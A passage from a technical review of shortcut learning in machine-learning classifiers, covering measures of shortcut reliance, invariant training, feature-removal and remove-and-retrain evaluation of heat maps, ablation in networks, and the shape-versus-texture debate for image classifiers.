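where n is the number of grid points, ŷᵢ is the model's decision at point i, coded as 0 or 1, and sᵢ and cᵢ are the shortcut and core values there. A model that follows only the shortcut scores 1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus the reliance of the optimal classifier.

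How much the optimal classifier relies on the shortcut depends on the data. In these simulations, the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut is 85% reliable, the optimal classifier gives it about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. At about 78% the optimal weight is zero, and below that it is negative, because the shortcut is then more useful for cancelling noise in the core feature (as a suppressor) than as evidence about the label.

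When the shortcut was 85% reliable and scaled up 64 times relative to the core feature, bias increased with the number of layers. Networks of purely linear units showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also have a mathematical account of this, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They make a feature slightly more available and calculate how much the function that the network learns would change. In a linear network the two features always have the same influence by this measure. In a ReLU network, feature 1 has more influence than feature 2 when

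a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² > 0

where a is the feature's scale and μ, which rises with predictivity, is the distance of its class averages from zero. A feature with half the μ of its rival therefore has more influence if its scale is more than twice as large. The proof assumes tightly clustered data and replaces part of the network's formula with a quadratic approximation. Even then, the difference appears only in the ninth derivative. This is better support for the direction of the bias than for its size.

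Results were similar with real photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive while making the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell far more steeply than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they shrank the background or removed its colour.

Even linear models can rely on a shortcut when a perfect feature is available. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input columns. One column contained the label itself, as −1 or +1. Another contained a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, multiplied by 10. The other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but scored below 40%, worse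 than guessing, on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Because the input always contained the label, 100% accuracy was possible on both datasets, so none of the drop was due to lost signal.

Standard training drives such a model towards the smallest weights that still separate the classes by a fixed margin. Because the shortcut's values are ten times as large, even a small weight on it has a large effect on the model's output. The shortcut is wrong on about 100 training examples, and the model gets those right by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new examples. On test data, the model was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut pointed to the correct label and about 30% where it did not.

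The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' linear networks had no noise columns to memorise, and their theory describes learning from the whole distribution rather than from a limited sample. Puli and colleagues also tried training objectives that discourage a model from having very large margins on some examples and small ones on others. With one of these, the linear model reached nearly perfect test accuracy. If lost signal had caused the fall in accuracy, no change in training could have reversed it.

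### When a model should ignore a feature

An obvious response to shortcuts is to require that a model ignore them. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, state a precise version of the requirement. A model is risk-invariant if its expected loss stays the same however the association between the shortcut and the label changes. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, apply this to detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, where the patient's sex affects the image and may also be correlated with the disease in the training data. The test populations they consider all have the form

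P(image | disease, sex) × P(disease) × P(sex | disease)

and only the last factor differs between them.

Ignoring the shortcut is enough to make a model robust to the shift. The expected loss is a weighted average over four groups, women and men with pneumonia and women and men without it. The shift changes the size of the groups but not the loss within each one. If a model does equally well on women and men with pneumonia, and equally well on women and men without it, changing the mix of women and men doesn't affect the expected loss.

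In the three-cue example, M is right on 98% of the inputs where s is right and on 72% of those where s is wrong. If s is right on a share q of inputs, M's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26q. Model A scores 90% in both groups, so it is invariant. A model that guesses at random is also invariant, so the useful target is the best invariant model. By accuracy, that is A, because no model that uses only c and d can exceed 90%.

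Makar and colleagues prove that the best invariant model is also the best model for data in which the shortcut and the label are independent. Training can imitate such data by weighting each example by P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where y is its label and v its shortcut value. In our example, inputs where s is right get a weight of 0.625 and those where it is wrong get 2.5, so each group has half of the total weight. Because heavy weights on a few examples make training erratic, they also add a penalty that pushes the network's internal representation to be independent of the shortcut.

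The argument requires that the shortcut and the label do not cause each other, and that the label's effects on the input can be separated from the shortcut's. Makar and D'Amour point out that heart conditions look very different in the heart traces of children and adults, so a model that reads these traces has to take age into account. Blaas and colleagues consider body mass index, which can contribute to thickening of the heart muscle and also affects the trace. If patients become heavier, this thickening becomes more common. Its probability given both the trace and the body mass index stays the same, but its probability given the trace alone generally changes.

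In a simulation with this structure, the predictor that used the extra variable stayed at its ceiling throughout the shifts, unlike one that left it out and one trained for invariance by Makar and colleagues' method. In another simulation of the same structure, including the extra variable hardly mattered because it added almost nothing to the trace. When the extra variable was merely correlated with the disease, including it could make predictions less robust. Knowing the causal structure is therefore more useful here than a general preference for fewer or more inputs.

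### When the correct label changes too

Correlations in the data cannot show which features a model should ignore. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates this with an artificial language of restaurant reviews. Every sentence consists of a food, a verb phrase and a description, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". Suppose that 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative. The food then predicts the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review never changes its sentiment. The correlation would reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi.

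Conversely, a word can affect a review's sentiment without helping to predict it on its own. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, "delicious" and "not" each appear equally often in both, yet changing either word reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein was responding to a proposal by Gardner and colleagues to treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. He concludes that deciding which correlations threaten robustness requires knowledge of the subject.

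The accuracy identity assumes that the labels are still correct after the inputs change, but a perturbation can change the correct answer too. For example, a perfect model should change its answer when someone deletes "not" from a sentence. If the experimenter marks the new answer against the old label, the model's accuracy falls even though it has made no mistake.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to sort such cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one being studied. A film director's name scores low on both for the sentiment of a review, so a model should ignore it, and swapping names is a fair test of whether it does.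 Negation is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it in combination with other words. A change in the model's answer when "not" is removed is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

Testing whether a model relies on a necessary feature alone requires keeping that feature and changing its context, so the result depends on the new context. Joshi and colleagues studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words. On high-overlap pairs where the right answer is "no", the language model RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% when the pairs came from the same source as its training data, but 56.2% on HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut. BERT-base, a smaller model, scored 82.5% and 12.9%.

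HANS also uses constructions that are rare in the training data, such as passive sentences and words like "probably". A careful human reader can solve both sets, so the ceiling is high on both and the difference in accuracy is nearly all shortfall. But some of that shortfall may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap. The accuracy identity does not separate these two causes, so treating all of a model's shortfall as shortcut reliance is risky unless the suspected feature is the only thing that changed.

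Joshi and colleagues then erased word overlap from the model's internal representation. Accuracy on the affected examples dropped sharply, but it barely changed when they erased a truly irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had added to some sentences. Balancing the training data did not make performance independent of overlap. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge, and that low-overlap pairs depend more on facts about the world.

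A model can also be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied handwritten-digit classifiers trained to keep their answer under any small change to the pixels. "Small" meant a short numerical distance between images, so a small change can still turn one digit into another. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but the robust models still answered "3".

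One of the models was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under any attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues made changes within that limit that were meant to alter which digit the image showed. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is about what guessing among ten digits would give. The guarantee was valid, but accuracy was measured against the original label even when the altered image showed a different digit.

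A distance measure that always agreed with human judgement would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They attribute the excessive stability to "overly robust" features, which predict the label well in the standard dataset and survive small changes but do not determine whether a digit is a 3. These features are shortcuts as the term is used here, and training for robustness had encouraged reliance on them.

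### Which shifts can reveal a shortcut

A shifted test set can count against a model that uses a shortcut only if the shift weakens or reverses that shortcut. In the three-cue example, M's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26q and A's is 90%, so M is the better model as long as s is right on more than about 69% of inputs. At a hospital where s is right 75% of the time, M scores 91.5% and still beats A, and the 1.3 points it has lost are all due to loss of signal. At 60%, M scores 87.6%, and ignoring the shortcut is the better policy.

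This is a small-scale version of the condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a shifted dataset is a reliable test if it reverses non-causal correlations or makes them sufficiently noisy. Small changes to a shortcut are not enough, because a model that uses it still outperforms one that doesn't.

The benchmark audit by Salaudeen and colleagues rests on the same reasoning. Accuracy on the line appears where using every available correlation still improves accuracy after the shift, so a benchmark that shows it rewards shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues call such benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts, although the benchmarks may be fine for other purposes. Stanford HAI reports that the audit covered image datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and that the team also found shortcuts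 in a collection of two million online comments. For better tests, the team recommends looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, presumably because these disrupt correlations that an ordinary change of hospital or camera leaves alone.

The correlation between original and shifted accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether a shortcut has failed. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make it negative, so a negative correlation does not prove that a shortcut is responsible. The correlation can also be positive when a shortcut has failed. With s fully reversed, M, A and S score 77.2%, 90% and 20%, and the correlation with their original scores is 0.93, because S is the worst model on both datasets and this outweighs the swap in rank between M and A. Three models are far too few for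 a real audit, but the same thing could happen in a larger collection that includes some very weak models. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the original data would be a better test.

### When removing a shortcut lowers accuracy

A model trained without a shortcut may be less accurate on new data, and an article from the Stanford AI Lab on Khani and Liang's *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* describes three reasons why. The core features may be too noisy to predict well on their own, as in the three-cue example, where training without s lowers accuracy by 2.8 points. Removing the shortcut may also damage core features, for instance when masking a person in a photograph also covers the barbell they are lifting. The third reason is Khani and Liang's contribution. They show that a lack of training data can make accuracy fall even if neither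 of the first two reasons applies.

The example has three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the target is exactly 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. The spurious feature s equals z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so it adds no information to the core features. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and the other core features at zero, so its target is 2 and s is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model uses the one with the smallest norm.

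Without s, the smallest weights that fit the training data are 2 on z₁ and zero on the rest. With s, the model can use a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which, when s is written in terms of the core features, amounts to predicting 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Using s therefore gives z₂ the correct weight and z₃ a weight with the wrong sign, although neither feature varies in the training data. Removing s increases the error on test data where z₂ varies a lot and reduces it where z₃ does. Khani and Liang show that even if the dataset is balanced so that s and the target are independent, one can still construct one test set on which removing s helps and another on which it hurts.

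They found a similar trade-off when a network had to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. The network received the photograph and a yes-or-no entry for earrings, and its overall accuracy was 82%. Training without the entry lowered accuracy by 1%, whereas swapping the entry's values in the model trained with it lowered accuracy by about 17%. The swap is a reversal in the sense used above. It destroys no information, so the entire 17% drop is due to reliance on the entry.

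Removing the entry reduced average accuracy only slightly, but the changes within groups were larger. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose substantially for those who wore only one of the two. The model that used the entry had been right on only 33% of the people who wore earrings but no lipstick.

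## Replacement values and retraining

In the three-cue example, removing a cue meant replacing it with a coin flip, and the new ceiling could be calculated directly. Removal is harder with real inputs. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so an experimenter who removes part of a picture has to put something in its place, such as a grey patch, zeros, a blur or shuffled pixels. The replacement can lower accuracy because it takes away information about the label, but also because it looks unlike the training images. If no training picture contained grey squares, the model's output on them can be arbitrary, as it is for the impossible rows produced by shuffling columns.

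### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer to find brain tumours in MRI scans. This type of network cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. When they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the model's prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the errors also leaned towards "healthy".

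This lean is called missingness bias, and the usual measure of it compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

missingness bias = D_KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on clean inputs)

The divergence D_KL is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal and grows as they become more different. But it does not measure unfamiliarity alone. Suppose 70% of scans show a tumour and the mask covers everything. Even the best possible classifier would then answer "tumour" every time and get a bias of ln(1/0.7), about 0.36.

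Some remedies make the replacement more realistic, while others train the model on masked inputs or change its architecture. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked pictures that a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, misclassifies and a vision transformer classifies correctly. A convolutional network needs a value at every position, whereas a vision transformer can skip the missing patches. The tumour classifier was also a vision transformer, but it received black patches, so the architecture helps only if the experimenter drops the masked patches.

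Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores, so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the clean one. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and often worked as well as retraining or better. When such a small correction restores the right answer, enough information must have survived the masking to reach the model's final scores.

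### Eleven replacement values compared

The deletion test judges a heat map by replacing the pixels it marks as most important and recording how fast the model's score falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) applied the test to more than 15 attribution methods, using eleven replacements that included zeros, random noise, average colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

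The same thing happens in a linear model. If pixel i has value xᵢ and weight wᵢ, setting it to zero changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ, so the ideal order of removal depends on the product of weight and value. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, so the ideal order depends on the weight alone. The two replacements therefore favour different heat maps for the same model.

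The team then scored each replacement on how much information it removed and how unfamiliar it made the picture. They measured information removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the replacement spread over the picture. They measured unfamiliarity by the distance, in the network's internal representation, between the altered picture and its nearest neighbour among familiar pictures. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also made the pictures more unfamiliar. Most of them also did not register as empty, since the network usually still predicted some class with confidence when a replacement filled the whole picture.

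Part of this trade-off may come from the first measure. Raw scores can fall because the evidence has been removed, or because the picture is strange and the network responds weakly to it. The measure also tests only one network, whereas loss of signal depends on what any model could still extract. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image, optimised until the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. It achieved a better trade-off than the others, which is not very surprising, since a layer of zeros contributes almost nothing to the class scores.

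Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model keeps the image familiar to the classifier, but it can fail badly at detecting shortcuts. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the experimenter removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The shortcut is still in the image, so the classifier appears not to need it.

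### Remove and retrain

Another approach accepts the strange replacement and makes the model used to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. (The lead author is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) The procedure tests a method for making heat maps:

1. Train a model and compute a heat map for every training and test image.
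2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked t% of pixels with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new model from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times, and do the same for other values of t.

A sharp fall in accuracy counts in favour of the heat map, because the pixels it picked out were hard to do without.

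Retraining controls for unfamiliarity. With the grey pixels in its training data, the model can learn that they carry no information. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on clean pictures. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the same model scored 0.5%, while a retrained one scored 63.53%. If we take 76.68% and 63.53% as the ceilings for clean and altered pictures, loss of signal explains about 13 of the 76 points that the original model lost. The other 63 are new shortfall, but they aren't evidence about shortcuts either way, because the pixels were chosen at random.

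To check the procedure where the answer is known, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 columns, of which four contain the signal:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, and y is positive when z > 0

Here z is the signal, η is noise that all the columns share, and ε is a little separate noise for each column. The lists a and d hold 16 fixed numbers each, and only the first four numbers in a are non-zero. The team fitted a linear model and removed the columns in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that lack the signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if those columns mattered, but with retraining it stayed steady until 75% of the columns were gone and the team began removing the informative ones.

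The twelve columns are suppressors, as defined earlier. They record η, which the linear model subtracts from the four columns that contain the signal. Replacing the twelve with a constant prevents this subtraction, but the retrained model can cancel η using the four remaining columns. The rapid fall therefore correctly reflects the original model's dependence on the twelve columns, while the flat curve shows that a model trained without them can still recover the signal.

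The main limit of retraining as a test of reliance is that the new model has the same architecture but starts from scratch, so it can use features that the first one ignored. In the three-cue example, model S uses only the shortcut s, so a correct explanation of S would name s. If the experimenter removes s and retrains, the best rule scores 90%, just 2.8 points below the ceiling on the original data. An explanation that wrongly named c would do better on the test, because removing c lowers the retrained model's score to 80%.

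Hooker and colleagues knew that overlapping features can hide a loss whenever a model is refitted, but they still took a fall in accuracy as good evidence that the removed pixels had mattered to the original model. Most strikingly, they found that three standard methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random choice of pixels and usually did worse. Either the heat maps are poor or the test is flawed, and later work found several flaws in the test.

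### Labels that leak through the mask

A heat map selects different pixels in each picture, so the pattern of grey pixels can itself reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heat map marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole in the same place. The retrained model can then use the position of the hole to classify the picture, so accuracy stays high and the good heat map gets a bad score.

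They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered picture gives about the class, which determines how well a retrained model can do. The first term on the right is what the pixel values add once the mask is known, which is the part the experimenter wants. The second is what the mask gives by itself. The third is what the mask would add to the altered picture. With a constant grey fill, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the information leaked by the mask.

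The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Rong and colleagues' fix, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for those directly beside it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones) plus a little noise. A consistent test should rank heat maps similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important. With a constant fill and retraining, the correlation between the rankings from the two orders was −0.01, and the new fill raised it to 0.61. The rankings were also similar with and without retraining (a correlation of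 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order), so they drop the retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

That is a worthwhile trade-off for ranking heat maps, but measuring loss of signal requires the accuracies themselves, which may differ even when the rankings agree. Interpolation can also restore information the experimenter meant to remove. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the average of its neighbours approximates an isolated missing pixel fairly well.

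Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a similar leak in systems that train one network to select features and another to predict from the selection. The two networks can learn to encode the answer in the choice of features. Their fix, EVAL-X, scores selections with a separate model trained on random subsets of the input, so the choice of features in its training data carries no information about the label. However, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to encode predictions in explanations of film reviews that the EVAL-X scores failed to flag. One of them searches for a single word that makes the evaluating model give the desired answer.

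In a study of shortcuts, the safest mask is the same for every input, such as a whole column or a fixed corner of the picture, because a constant mask carries no information about the label. Cutting out an object along its outline is riskier because the hole still shows the object's shape, for example that of a bird.

### Blurred heat maps score better

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) bases its criticism on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a heat map without using the model cannot add information about the model. If such processing improves the score, a map can score better without being more informative about the model.

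They construct a case with two coin flips, x₁ and x₂, where the label is x₁. A heat map gives the top rank to whichever flip is important to the model, which is x₁ half the time. In the other half, removing the top-ranked flip leaves the label visible, so the best retrained model is right 75% of the time. A constant map that always ranks x₁ first lowers retrained accuracy to 50%, a perfect score, although it doesn't depend on the model at all.

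Song and colleagues found a similar effect with real pictures. Blurring heat maps on three image datasets improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the Remove-and-Debias score in 78 of 81. Blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, which makes them harder to fill in from their surroundings. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained model still scored 62% when a random 90% of pixels were removed, but only 5% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed.

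The criticism is serious for anyone ranking heat maps, but it matters much less for estimating a ceiling. A large rectangle destroys more information than scattered dots, and the retrained accuracies of 62% and 5% reflect this correctly. They would mislead only a reader who used them to judge the original model.

The choice to remove pixels matters for a related reason. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out that if the difference between two classes is spread over many pixels, any one of them may be enough to tell the classes apart, so accuracy holds until all of them are gone. If the same data are described with rotated axes, so that a single coordinate holds the whole difference, removing that coordinate is enough to lower accuracy. Their alternative shifts each picture against the direction of its heat map and uses a generative model to make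 the result realistic again, which brings back the risk of repainting the snow.

### Information the first model left unused

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace many of the poor scores to residual information, the signal left after removing everything the heat map ranked highly. (This is a different Cai from the one in the West Virginia example.) Some of this signal is in features that the first model never learned to use, or did not need because other features duplicated them. A faithful heat map ranks these features low, so they are left in the data and the retrained model learns to use them.

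They also describe a less obvious source. Heat maps give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class, and removing the highest-scoring features first leaves these in place. Suppose that of every 100 pictures of handwritten digits with a certain pen stroke, 70 belong to class B and 30 to class A. The stroke is the main evidence for class B, so it gets a high score and is removed from those pictures, but it gets a negative score in the class A pictures and stays. After removal, only class A pictures still have the stroke, so what was a weak clue to the class is now a perfect one.

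On CIFAR-10, the team removed the top 90% of pixels as ranked by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. The retrained model scored 84.2%, compared with 63.3% after random removal. When they kept only the top 10%, the retrained model scored 83.5%, so the top and bottom 10% of pixels were about equally useful to a new model.

Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-ranked features and measure how much accuracy they support. They also suggest adjusting the original model rather than training a new one. In the strictest version, they adjust only its final layer, so the result still depends on what the original model learned. Hooker and colleagues had tried keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them, and thought this barely distinguished one heat map from another. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed and unsigned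 scores.

The strict version comes closer to testing the original model, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Cai and colleagues cite as support that Integrated Gradients ranks first in the small experiments, as its theory predicts, but such a test should help decide whether that theory holds in practice. On a larger transformer, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random. Keeping pixels also creates a mask, which can leak the label just as the mask from removing pixels can.

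### Misleading values inside a network

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks face the same problem with individual components. To see what a component does, they ablate it by replacing its output with some other value, then measure how much the network's predictions change. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or produce a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

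Common choices for the replacement are zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other random input. None of these depends on the current input, so all of them delete the same information, and any difference between their effects must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f(x, a), f(x))]

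where f(x) is the network's normal output, f(x, a) its output with the component fixed at a, and L the loss. No replacement that ignores the input can do better. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the losses from constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that require the model to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the loss from the best constant was 11.1% of that from zeros, 33.0% of that from averages and 17.7% of that from random values. Most of what the older methods measured was therefore spoofing. Even the best constant may give later layers slightly misleading input, so the remaining loss is an upper limit on the harm from deletion in that fixed network.

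It is still not the loss of signal, because the rest of the network cannot adapt, just as M could not adapt to a shuffled s.

A misleading replacement value can also produce the expected answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push a network into internal states it does not normally reach. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate pathways that normal inputs leave inactive. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions had succeeded only because of the planted pathways. They tested whether distance from normal internal states could identify those interventions. On a task about pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.21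 and 0.46.

One of these measures was the distance to the nearest neighbour, the kind of measure that Picard and colleagues used for altered pictures. The settings differ, and Liu and Chen's own detector flagged almost no suspicious successes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. Still, a low distance is weak evidence that a replacement value is neutral.

### Retrained models as estimates of the ceiling

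Retraining is therefore a questionable way to judge heat maps, but it provides a reference model for estimating the ceiling. When the perturbation removes the image, a text-only model trained on radiology questions serves as the reference.

No model can exceed the accuracy ceiling, so the reference model's accuracy is a lower bound on the ceiling, apart from chance variation in the test sample. How close the bound is to the ceiling depends on the type of model, the amount of data and the training. The table shows how much these factors can matter in experiments by Cai and colleagues. It gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures that keep only 10% of their pixels, chosen by Integrated Gradients or at random.

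| Training on the altered pictures | Top 10% kept | Random 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from scratch, all the data | 83.9% | 63.3% |
| Whole network, adjusted, 20% of the data | 70.0% | 42.2% |
| Final layer only, 10% of the data | 31.6% | 19.1% |

The pictures are altered in the same way in every row, so each column's ceiling is the same across rows. Someone who saw only the last row would estimate the first column's ceiling at 32% and conclude that the perturbation had destroyed most of the signal, when at least 84% was attainable.

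The ImageNet figures carry the same risk. Hooker and colleagues tuned their training settings once for each dataset and used them for every altered version. If those settings suit unaltered images better, the true loss of signal on ImageNet was probably smaller than 13 points. But the estimate for the original data is also a lower bound, and if it falls further below its true value than the estimate for the altered data does, the true loss was larger than 13 points.

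Comparing the reference model with model M on the same altered inputs takes no extra work and can show that the reference accuracy is below the ceiling. Suppose that s has been removed from the three-cue data, and that a poorly trained reference model follows d and scores 80%. If M still scores 85%, the ceiling must be higher than 80%. The best estimate of the ceiling is the highest accuracy that any model achieves on the altered data, preferably confirmed on fresh examples, since the best of many scores on one test set is partly luck.

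The bound applies to the altered inputs, including any clue that the alteration introduced. If the mask leaks the label, a reference model can score well while barely using the remaining features. Training another model on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, shows how much of the score the leak could explain.

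## Perturbing trained image and sound classifiers

To find out what an existing classifier relies on, researchers perturb its test inputs without changing its weights. Retraining a model can help estimate how much signal a perturbation leaves, but it produces a different model from the one under investigation. The perturbation can either make two cues indicate different classes, to test which one the classifier follows, or weaken a single cue, to test how much accuracy remains. Studies using these two designs have reached opposite conclusions about whether image classifiers depend more on an object's shape or on its texture, such as fur or bark.

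### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet on silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse, but they had not been trained on drawings, so their errors could have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing texture. The team therefore made images that were closer to photographs but had conflicting shape and texture.

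They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A typical result has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The sources were 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks classified correctly, and they yielded 1,280 conflicting pictures. People and networks chose among 16 categories, and the team calculated

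shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula excludes answers that matched neither source. People's shape preference was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks.

The preference depended heavily on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape preference of 81%.

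This new network can also serve as a reference model. The original ResNet-50 included the right category in its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary pictures but only 16.4% of repainted ones. The new network scored 79.0% on the repainted pictures, so loss of signal explains about 14 of the 76.5 points that the original lost. The rest could come from reliance on texture or from the unfamiliar brushwork. The new network scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which were just as unfamiliar to it, so a change of style alone need not make a network fail, which favours the texture explanation.

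### Objections to the conflicting pictures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflicting pictures favour texture. The texture sources contain more than texture. The "bottle" texture, for instance, is a picture of many bottles, including their shapes and colours. Style transfer also repaints the background, so the texture cue fills the whole picture while the shape cue fills only part of it. They add that participants answered by clicking on icons showing the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape. But the icons cannot have influenced the networks, and they seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

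The pictures are also hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, participants reached 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. CNNs that could choose any ImageNet category named the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither.

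Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape preference, 80%, as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture. Something like this happened when Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with fewer and fewer bits. Accuracy fell while shape preference on the conflicting pictures rose. On their own benchmark, the networks became worse at recognising both cues.

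That benchmark presents each cue separately. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. A network's score for a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the right category's position in the network's ranking of all categories. By this measure a standard ResNet-50 has almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the conflicting pictures. But the shape and texture scores come from different categories, so the balance between them depends partly on which categories the researchers picked. Kim and colleagues also validate the benchmark by checking that various training methods change the scores in the expected direction, which is fairly weak support when those expectations are disputed.

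### Suppressing one cue at a time

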